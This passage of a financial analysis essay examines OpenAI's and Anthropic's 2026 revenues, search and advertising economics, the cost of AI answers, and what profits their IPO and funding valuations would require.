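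An outside estimate also points to business customers as a source of revenue. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) cites a report by Menlo Ventures, which estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what companies spend on language models through the programming interface, close to double OpenAI's share. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it is not a neutral source.

Prices are falling, as Quiggin expected. Price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so heavier use must have added about $6 billion. Competition is costing Anthropic money, but so far customers have responded to the lower prices by buying much more.

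### OpenAI's reported results

OpenAI's revenue reportedly reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $6.7 billion in the second, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s quarterly revenue reportedly hits $10bn as its losses grow* (2026) collects the press reports behind these figures, including documents that The Wall Street Journal saw. OpenAI declined to comment on Bloomberg's report of the revenue.

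"Adjusted" means OpenAI leaves out some costs. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Journal's, puts the cost of paying staff in shares at $2.6 billion for the quarter. Including this cost raises the loss to $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for every dollar of revenue.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that most of the company's revenue now comes from businesses (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (金融界, 2026) reports that businesses and consumers each bring in about half, and that business revenue doubled in the third quarter. Both statements can be true if the business share is slightly above 50%.

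Businesses would account for about three-quarters of OpenAI's $3.3 billion revenue increase from the second quarter to the third if they paid $5 billion in the third, double the $2.5 billion they paid in the second. On those figures, consumer revenue rose from $4.2 billion to $5 billion, a smaller increase even though ChatGPT is best known as a consumer product. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to new models, price cuts and agents that help customers automate work.

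The consumer half of OpenAI's revenue comes almost entirely from subscriptions. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, about a tenth of the roughly one billion people who use ChatGPT each week. Advertising had reached an annual run rate of $1 billion in August. At that rate, ads would bring in $0.25 billion a quarter, leaving about $4.75 billion from subscribers, or around $16 a month each. The figure is somewhat higher if the 100 million includes employees whose companies pay for them.

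### Why OpenAI had two run rates

Several news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion in September 2026, but in October the figure was $50 billion. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) attributed the gap to a difference in accounting. Some commentators took the change as an admission that the business was weaker than OpenAI had claimed.

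OpenAI and Anthropic both sell some of their services through cloud companies. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $30 (an invented share). Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and $30 of expenses, while OpenAI would record $70 of revenue. Either way, $70 is left. OpenAI had prepared the $70 billion figure because investors wanted a number comparable to Anthropic's. By OpenAI's usual method, the run rate is $50 billion.

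Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, which affects any comparison between them. As each company reports it, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 70% higher than OpenAI's. Counting OpenAI's revenue Anthropic's way raises its run rate. If its quarterly revenue rose by the same proportion, it would be about $14 billion, and Anthropic's lead would shrink to about 21%. OpenAI's loss would be the same in dollars but smaller as a percentage of revenue.

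The $50 billion run rate implies revenue of about $4.2 billion in September, which leaves only $5.8 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July and August together. September's revenue would then be more than 40% higher than the average of the previous two months. OpenAI may have grown that fast, since it had new models to sell, or it may have calculated the run rate from an unusually good few weeks. The $10 billion is the safer figure because it covers the whole quarter.

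### How much of this could be payment for search

Neither company reports what it earns from search, but their consumer revenue gives a rough upper limit on what consumers pay for it. OpenAI's consumer revenue was about $5 billion in the third quarter. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue still came from sales not based on usage, that adds $3.4 billion, for a total of $8.4 billion, or 31% of the two companies' combined revenue of $27 billion. Search would account for all of that only if every subscriber and advertiser were paying for nothing else. In usage records, search makes up between a fifth and a half of ChatGPT messages, which would lower the consumer figure to between 6% and 16%.

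Those percentages assume that people pay for each use in proportion to how often they ask for it, which may not be true. Someone might look up facts every day with the free version, then subscribe because of one long writing project.

Businesses also buy search. A law firm may pay by usage to have a model find every contract with a particular clause, and a startup that offers AI search may rent its model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies report this revenue under the same heading as programming, so their accounts don't show how much search brings in overall. The accounts do show that these companies don't earn most of their money by selling answers to the public.

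### How a search engine earns money

Most people search the web for free. Advertisers pay for it, mainly for searches by people who are about to buy something.

When someone searches for "emergency plumber", Google runs an automatic auction for the ad space on the results page. Each advertiser has already set the most it will pay for a click. Google normally earns money only when someone clicks, so it also estimates how likely the user is to click on each ad. Suppose Ahmed's firm bids $20 and 5% of people who see its ad will click, while Brenda's bids $30 and only 2% will click. Ahmed's ad would earn Google an average of up to $1.00 each time it is shown, and Brenda's up to $0.60, so Ahmed's goes first. The real formula also includes the quality of the ad and the page it leads to.

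Ahmed, a plumber, can afford to pay $20 for a click on his search ad because the person searching has a burst pipe. If one in ten people who click becomes a customer and an average job brings in $400, each click brings his firm an average of $40 in sales. Advertisers bid little on "capital of Peru" because the person asking wants a fact and will leave once they have it. A search engine answers many such questions at its own expense so that people will also use it when they need a plumber.

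The value of a search business therefore depends on what people ask it. Plain fact-finding makes up about a sixth to a fifth of chatbot use, but much of it has no commercial value. In OpenAI's 2025 study, messages about choosing products and about recipes together added only three percentage points to the total. Requests for advice may be worth more. Someone who asks how to stop a boiler leaking may need a plumber within the hour, though the researchers would have counted the message as practical guidance.

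### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a last resort. The company said in August that its ad business had reached a run rate of $1 billion.

ChatGPT's advertising business then expanded quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that OpenAI counts more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at an industry event that the annualized run rate had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the latest pace may reflect a seasonal peak.

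A short peak can raise a run rate sharply while bringing in little money. At $2 billion a year, ChatGPT's ads earn about $5.5 million a day, and at $3 billion they earn about $8.2 million. If the higher rate lasted only a week, OpenAI would earn about $19 million extra, even though the run rate had risen by $1 billion. Retailers spend heavily on ads at that time of year, so the January and February figures will be a better guide.

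Advertising would contribute little to OpenAI's 2026 revenue even if the $3 billion pace held through December. If the annual run rate rose steadily from zero in February to $1 billion at the end of August and $2 billion by the end of November, and December ran at $3 billion, ads would bring in about $0.9 billion for the year. That is less than 3% of the roughly $35 billion in revenue OpenAI has projected.

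The $3 billion from ads comes to about $3 a year for each of roughly a billion weekly users. A paying user brings in about $190, as much as 60 people do through ads. Average spending per advertiser also seems to have fallen, from $50,000 a year (a $1 billion run rate across 20,000 advertisers) to $20,000 ($2 billion across 100,000). One would expect this when many small businesses are trying a new service, and some of them will spend more if the ads work.

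Ads in ChatGPT might work well, because a conversation can reveal more than a search query. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system in which a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages before an ad auction takes place. Someone who has told ChatGPT about their flat feet, their first marathon and a budget of $120 is much easier to sell to than someone who types "running shoes" into a search engine. The personal nature of these conversations also makes advertising risky for OpenAI, since users who suspect that an advertiser has influenced ChatGPT's advice may stop asking for it.

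### What Google earns from search

Alphabet's annual report for 2025 put revenue from Google search and some smaller products at about $225 billion, up from $198 billion in 2024. At its holiday pace, ChatGPT's advertising would bring in a little over 1% of that in a year.

ChatGPT is closer to Google in usage than in ad revenue. OpenAI puts ChatGPT's search volume at about a fifth of Google's. If ChatGPT earned as much from each search as Google does, its ads would bring in about $45 billion a year, fifteen times their run rate after Cyber Monday. However, Google has had more than twenty years to recruit advertisers.

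Google's revenue also shows that a search business can be large. At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together would bring in about $108 billion a year, less than half of what Google search brought in during 2025. Anyone who argues that AI companies will earn too little because they only offer better search therefore has to explain why those companies would not take a large part of Google's business.

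The usual explanation is that Google can offer better search too. It already has the users and the advertisers, and it can put an AI answer at the top of a page people already visit. Pejic points to its control of everything from chips to smartphones and thinks it is gaining ground with consumers. Suppose someone searches for a hotel in Lisbon, reads Google's AI summary and clicks the same hotel ad they would have clicked before. They get better service, but Google earns nothing extra and has to pay for the summary. This is close to Davies's argument that AI search brings Google little new money.

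Google's search revenue grew faster each quarter in 2025 as the company showed AI answers to more people, so its results show no sign that those answers have hurt it. Year-over-year growth was 10% in the first quarter, 12% in the second, 15% in the third and 17% in the fourth, which Alphabet reported in February 2026. Search revenue for the full year rose by about $26 billion, more than five times Anthropic's entire revenue for 2025.

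The growth in Google's search revenue is evidence against the view that better search cannot bring in new revenue, but it doesn't refute it. Advertisers may have spent more because the economy was growing or because Google had improved its ad tools. To isolate the effect of AI answers, Google would have to compare ad revenue from similar users with and without them, and outsiders can't run that experiment. The growth also weakens the idea that chatbots are already taking Google's most valuable customers. If large numbers of people had moved their questions about hotels and plumbers to ChatGPT, search revenue growth should have slowed.

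### What an answer costs

An AI answer costs more than a list of links because the model computes every word when the user asks. In February 2023 Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Reuters also cited Morgan Stanley's estimate that an ordinary search cost about a fifth of a cent. On those figures, an AI answer cost about two cents.

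Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so its $225 billion in search revenue comes to about 4.5 cents per search. Generating an AI answer for every search at two cents each would have cost $100 billion a year, nearly half of that revenue.

In October 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the company had cut the cost of these answers by more than 90% in 18 months. A 90% cut would bring the 2023 estimate down to about a fifth of a cent per answer. If Google adds a summary to 42% of searches, the share Agarwal and Sen found in their American sample, the summaries would cost about $4 billion a year, or less than 2% of its search revenue. This figure combines an outside estimate with the company's own claim, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Even so, the cost of short summaries is no longer a good reason to expect AI search to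 ruin Google.

The cost of answering searches is a bigger problem for a newcomer with little advertising. If ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches as Google, or about a trillion a year, its ads bring in about 0.3 cents per search at a pace of $3 billion a year. An answer that costs 0.2 cents would leave only about 0.1 cents per search to pay for staff, training new models and free users' other messages.

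Research by an agent that searches many times costs even more. If one report took 50 times as much computing as a short summary, it would cost about 10 cents, more than twice what Google earns from an average search. Advertising could still pay for a report on which van to buy, but probably not for one on the causes of the First World War. A subscription is a more natural way to charge for that kind of work.

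### Visits that no longer reach other websites

AI answers also take visitors away from the websites that supply the information, a loss that appears in neither Google's accounts nor OpenAI's. Agarwal and Sen measured a 38% drop in clicks on searches with a summary, which comes to roughly ten fewer visits for every 100 searches of all kinds.

A gardening site that gets a million visits a month from Google and earns $20 in advertising per thousand visits would make $20,000 a month from them. If all those visits came from searches that now show a summary, and the site lost 38% of them, that income would fall to $12,400. The site would still have to pay people to write and check its articles. Google might lose nothing, because it charges for clicks on ads, not for clicks on ordinary links.

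The loss could eventually affect AI search too. A site that can't cover its costs may stop publishing, put its articles behind a paywall or block the programs that collect them, as some news publishers had done by the time of the Tow Center's test. AI companies would then have to pay for material they now get free, or answer from fewer and worse pages. Agarwal and Sen's two-week experiment was too short to show whether any website cut back its work as a result.

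## What the valuations require

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion of revenue a year. In November 2026, investors bought its shares at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times that revenue. Anthropic was only roughly breaking even, so they were paying for future profits. Simple arithmetic shows how large those profits would have to be and whether a search business could produce them.

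### What investors have paid

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, and another 313 million at the same price to seven technology companies. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, a quarter less than the $2 trillion some had expected.

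The share price has moved a great deal since. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. Pejic puts them at about $82 in late November and above $110 a week later. On 4 December they were trading 45% above the IPO price, at about $120 (Forlini, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, 2026).

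News outlets disagree about what these prices make Anthropic worth. At the first-day closing price of $97.17, ABC News gives a valuation of $1.75 trillion and Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, gives $1.27 trillion. These figures imply about 18 billion and 13 billion shares respectively. The lower count may leave out some classes of shares. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) also appears to use the lower count, since it equates a price of $118.86 on 3 December with $1.57 trillion. Only the higher count fits the $1.5 trillion valuation at the IPO price, and on that count Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion on 4 December.

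Between late November and 1 December, the valuation rose by half a trillion dollars. Pejic attributes the rise to Anthropic's inclusion in a stock index and to news that its models might have broken some encryption standards. Funds that track an index have to buy its shares whatever the price. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that one research firm expects such funds to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. The two sales in November also covered only about 8% of the company, and a price set under these conditions is a poor forecast of profits in 2036.

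OpenAI's latest valuation, $1.25 trillion, comes from a funding round that is still incomplete. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, reports that OpenAI had received about $11 billion by 6 November, with up to $9 billion still to come. Friar, the chief financial officer, confirmed the valuation on television. Investors have therefore paid this price, but for less than 1% of the company. In March, they invested over ten times as much, $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion. In early December, OpenAI was still struggling to raise the full $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report that Forlini cites. Pejic doubts that public investors would pay anything near $1.25 trillion.

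Both companies have also promised to buy computing capacity. The Korea Times puts Anthropic's commitments at nearly $900 billion. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, a figure now more than a year old. If Anthropic had to pay its $900 billion in equal parts over ten years, it would owe $90 billion a year, and its revenue would have to grow by a third from the third-quarter pace just to cover those payments.

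### The profit behind a price

Suppose an investor buys Anthropic shares at the $1.5 trillion valuation, plans to hold them for ten years and wants a return of 10% a year. The company must then be worth $1.5 trillion × 1.1¹⁰, or about $3.9 trillion, at the end. If buyers at that time will pay 25 times a year's profit, Anthropic must be earning $156 billion a year. In general,

required yearly profit in year N = price × (1 + r)ᴺ ÷ exit multiple

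Here r is the yearly return the investor wants, and the exit multiple is the price buyers will pay for the company at the end, divided by its yearly profit then. The formula assumes the company pays no dividends and issues no new shares.

For comparison, Alphabet made a profit of about $132 billion in 2025. If Anthropic kept 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it would need $622 billion in revenue, about nine times its current pace. That means growing by about 25% a year for ten years.

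The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest:

| Assumption | Yearly profit needed | Revenue at a 25% margin |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion price, 10% return, ten years, multiple of 25 | $156 billion | $622 billion |
| Return of 15% | $243 billion | $971 billion |
| Exit multiple of 15 | $259 billion | $1,037 billion |
| Exit multiple of 35 | $111 billion | $445 billion |
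| Five years | $97 billion | $387 billion |
| Price of $2.2 trillion (4 December) | $228 billion | $913 billion |
| Price of $1.25 trillion (OpenAI) | $130 billion | $519 billion |

The five-year figure is smaller, but harder to reach, because revenue would have to grow by about 42% a year.

The profit margin matters as much as anything in the table. Microsoft kept about 36% of its revenue as profit in its 2025 financial year, while Walmart keeps about 3%. If competition held Anthropic to a 10% margin, it would need nearly $1.6 trillion in revenue to justify its valuation. Anthropic's operating margin was about 9% in the second quarter of 2026 and slightly negative in the third.

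An investor also has to allow for failure. If there is a one-in-three chance that the shares become worthless, the profit has to reach $233 billion in the other cases for the average return to stay at 10%.

New shares also raise the requirement, because each existing share then has a claim on less of the profit. Cameron reports that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares, at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. If the count of 18 billion shares excludes these options and awards, the company needs $181 billion in profit instead of $156 billion. If it instead issued 2% more shares every year for ten years, it would need $190 billion. Shares sold for cash hurt existing shareholders less than shares given to staff, because the company can invest the cash.

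To justify the IPO price and OpenAI's latest price, the two companies together would need about $285 billion in yearly profit on $1.14 trillion in revenue. The 191 technology companies in a broad index of American shares had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion in 2025 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*). The two companies would therefore need revenue equal to nearly half that total, with a profit margin of 25%.

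### A business made only of search

The search claim holds that a search business cannot earn this much. Google's search revenue of about $225 billion in 2025 provides a test. Suppose AI companies took a quarter, half or all of it, and earned nothing else. Running the formula backwards gives the most that an investor should pay today:

price = profit in year N × exit multiple ÷ (1 + r)ᴺ

The next table again assumes a 10% return, ten years and a multiple of 25. In the cautious case, search revenue stays at its 2025 level and the AI companies keep 25% of their share as profit. In the generous case, search revenue grows by 10% a year and they keep 40%, which is closer to the profit margin of Google's advertising business.

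| Share of Google's search revenue | Cautious case | Generous case |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $136 billion | $563 billion |
| Half | $271 billion | $1,125 billion |
| All | $542 billion | $2,250 billion |

Anthropic and OpenAI are together valued at $2.75 trillion, using Anthropic's IPO price and OpenAI's latest price, or about $3.45 trillion using Anthropic's price of 4 December. Even in the generous case, taking all of Google's search business would not cover either figure. The proposition about revenue therefore holds for the two companies together.

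This conclusion is less secure for one company alone. If OpenAI took half of Google's search business in the generous case, it would be worth nearly what its latest investors valued it at. That is possible, but OpenAI's advertising business was running at $3 billion a year in early December, so it would have to grow a great deal. The higher cost of AI answers also makes a 40% margin optimistic.

The table omits subscriptions, which some people buy mainly to look things up. If search accounts for 6% to 16% of the two companies' revenue, as estimated earlier, consumers pay them $6 billion to $17 billion a year for search. In the cautious case, even $17 billion a year adds only about $41 billion to what an investor should pay.

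Most of these companies' revenue comes from programmers and other business users, so investors have not priced them as search businesses. The prices depend mainly on how much that revenue can grow and how much of it the companies can keep.

### How fast revenue can grow

Recent revenue growth has been far above the 25% a year that the base case requires. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, combines the revenue run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic so that gains one company made at the other's expense cancel out. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

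They offer two explanations for the acceleration in 2026. In one, coding agents became good enough to use in late 2025, which set off a burst of sales that will soon fade, as happened after ChatGPT's launch. In the other, each improvement attracts a new group of customers, and further bursts will follow when models can take on large projects or other kinds of office work. They also distinguish between sales due to better models and sales due to more people adopting existing ones. Adoption usually slows after a few years, but it would keep revenue rising for a while even if models stopped improving.

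Growth at this rate cannot last, because revenue that tripled every year from this level would match the world economy in about six years. You and Bye describe a more ordinary path in which growth slows to 100% a year, then 50%, then 20% or 30%. Starting from the two companies' third-quarter pace of $108 billion a year, one year of doubling, one of 50% growth and eight of 20% would produce about $1.4 trillion, more than the $1.14 trillion they need. If growth instead fell immediately to 30% and then stayed at 15%, they would reach about $490 billion over the same ten years, less than half of what they need.

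Sceptical forecasts have a poor record here. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. AI experts also underestimated the pace, though by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

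Todd's results are a good reason to distrust claims that revenue growth must be about to stop. They are much weaker evidence about valuations, because he scored technical progress and sales, while a share price depends on profit. Eighteen months is also a short test of a ten-year forecast, and forecasters who underestimate a boom may not underestimate what follows.

The autumn figures are less encouraging. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini cites, OpenAI ended November with a run rate of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own plan. The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model only in mid-November, so its reception can hardly explain the lack of growth in October.

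Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that customers had not increased their spending. He describes OpenAI's run rate as revenue from active subscriptions plus a projection, based on recent data, of how much customers will use its products. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure. If Landymore is right, the run rate should change quickly when usage does, so two flat months are more informative than they would be for a company that sells only yearly contracts.

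To justify its latest valuation, OpenAI needs to grow by about 26% a year for ten years, or roughly 2% a month. Two months without growth have therefore left it only about 4% behind. Cash is a more urgent problem. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in 2026, according to The Information, and a person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it has $130 billion. At that rate, the money would last a little under three years. If growth did not resume, the company would have to sell more shares, perhaps at a lower price.

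### Paying for the data centres

AI companies' customers also have to pay, indirectly, for the data centres. David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, estimated how much in *AI's $600B Question*, published in June 2024. He expected Nvidia's revenue to reach a rate of $150 billion a year by the end of that year. Chips make up about half the cost of a data centre, so he doubled this to $300 billion to include buildings, energy and other costs. He doubled it again to $600 billion so that the companies using the chips could keep half of their revenue after paying for computing. Even with generous assumptions about what the industry was earning, he found that it fell about $500 billion short.

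The same method gives a much larger figure for 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for the year, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). That sum already includes buildings, so only the second doubling applies, which gives $1.48 trillion. Exponential View, a research company that You and Bye cite, estimates that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. Revenue has grown, but the gap has also grown, to about $1.3 trillion.

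This comparison is too harsh because it sets the cost of equipment that lasts for years against one year's revenue. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. If all the equipment from 2025 and 2026 lasts five years, customers have to pay 2 × ($410 billion + $740 billion) ÷ 5, or $460 billion a year. That is a little over twice the current market, which could grow that much in a year at its recent pace. The companies also use some of the equipment for older businesses, such as Meta's advertising. But if they keep spending $740 billion every year, the required revenue will eventually rise to the full $1.48 trillion a year.

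Many of those purchases are already under contract. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports Bloomberg's count for these four companies and Oracle. The total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Adding Anthropic's $900 billion would count some spending twice, because Amazon and Google will use Anthropic's payments to cover some of their own bills. If Anthropic could not pay, Amazon and Google would still owe their suppliers.

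George Lee of Goldman Sachs expects the industry to eventually spend $7 trillion to $8 trillion on AI infrastructure. He is more optimistic about AI than his colleague Covello, but he told the same Goldman podcast that taking over existing profits would not cover that spending, Lichtenberg reports. A 10% return on $7.5 trillion is $750 billion a year, before the cost of replacing worn-out chips. At a 40% margin, Google's search business earns about $90 billion a year. Lee thinks the spending can pay off only if AI creates new economic activity, so he agrees with the search claim that replacing services such as search would not be enough.

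Some of the money also comes from companies that profit from the spending. The buyers of Anthropic's $26 billion private placement were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, all of which sell chips or computing capacity. Suppose a chip maker pays $5 billion for an AI company's shares, and the AI company spends the $5 billion on chips that cost $2 billion to make. The chip maker reports $5 billion in sales and $3 billion in gross profit, though no money has come from outside the deal. In effect, it has exchanged chips that cost it $2 billion for shares, which is a good investment if the shares hold their value and a $2 billion loss if they become worthless.

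Investors call this circular financing. It could make demand for chips look stronger than it is, and it ties the suppliers' fortunes to their customers'. It cannot explain most of Anthropic's growth, because the $26 billion was less than a quarter of what the company raised in November and does not count as revenue. Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who use its models, although some of them are startups that also depend on investors' money.

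### Who keeps the gains

Anthropic was expected to tell investors that its potential market exceeds $30 trillion a year, according to an August report in The Wall Street Journal that Dina describes. The figure covers all the work AI models could complete, so it includes employers' spending on wages as well as software. Companies often make such estimates before an IPO. Uber claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019 by including the mileage of every private car in the world.

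The $622 billion that Anthropic needs is about 2% of the estimated $30 trillion. But the estimate values work at what people charge for it, and employers will use AI largely because it is cheaper. Suppose models could do a third of this work, for which employers now pay $10 trillion a year, and competition held the price to 5% of that amount. Employers would save $9.5 trillion a year, and the AI companies would share $500 billion in revenue, less than half of what Anthropic and OpenAI need between them.

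In that example, the search claim badly understates what AI can do, because models have taken over a vast amount of work unrelated to search. The valuations are still too high, because customers get nearly all the benefit.

Prices are already falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. If the price of a task falls that much, customers must buy 13 times as much of it for revenue to stay the same. So far they have bought more, and they have also moved to better and more expensive models. But new competing models keep arriving. Forlini reports that Google's latest model was taking market share within days of its release in late November, and that Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December.

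Pejic argues that money translates almost directly into better models, so the few companies with access to capital should face less competition. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion in November, which a startup could not easily match. If customers will pay extra for the best model and only two or three companies can afford to build one, margins could stay high. Capital gives those companies less protection against Google, which has its own chips and a search business that can fund them.

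In the past, customers have kept most of the gains from new technology. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that innovators captured only about 2.2% of the value of technological advances in the United States between 1948 and 2001. If AI followed that average, it would have to create about $13 trillion of value a year, roughly a tenth of the world economy, for Anthropic and OpenAI to earn the $285 billion they need. The share varies widely, and Google has certainly done better than most. Still, investors who expect AI companies to keep a large share are assuming that these companies will be exceptions.

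Covello doubts that customers are gaining from AI. In June 2026 he said the debate depends entirely on whether companies make or save money when they use it. He thought many were losing more than they had been two years earlier, partly because they were putting agents to work on data that was not ready for them. In support, Lichtenberg cites an MIT finding that 95% of organizations saw no return from their AI trials, and an EY survey in which 99% of companies reported losses from AI-related risks. Neither figure is conclusive, because trials often fail with any new technology and the EY figure counts losses without subtracting gains. The ninefold rise in spending by Anthropic's existing customers suggests that many of them are gaining something, though fear of falling behind could explain part of the rise.

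Customers must earn a return on AI to justify the valuations, but that alone is not enough. Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $50 to process a claim, and a model can do it just as well for $2 of computing. If only one company sold such a model, it could charge $45 and make $43 per claim. If three companies sold equally good ones, the price might fall to $3. The insurer would save $47 per claim and easily pass Covello's test, but the AI company would make only $1.

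Suppliers can also take the gains. Covello said that chip makers were capturing nearly all the value while the companies that bought their chips lost money. In 16 years of covering chip companies, he had never seen them prosper like this at their customers' expense. He thinks this cannot last, so he now prefers shares in the big cloud companies to shares in chip makers, the reverse of his 2024 advice. If chip prices fall, costs will fall for all AI companies, and competition could force them to pass that saving on to the insurer too.
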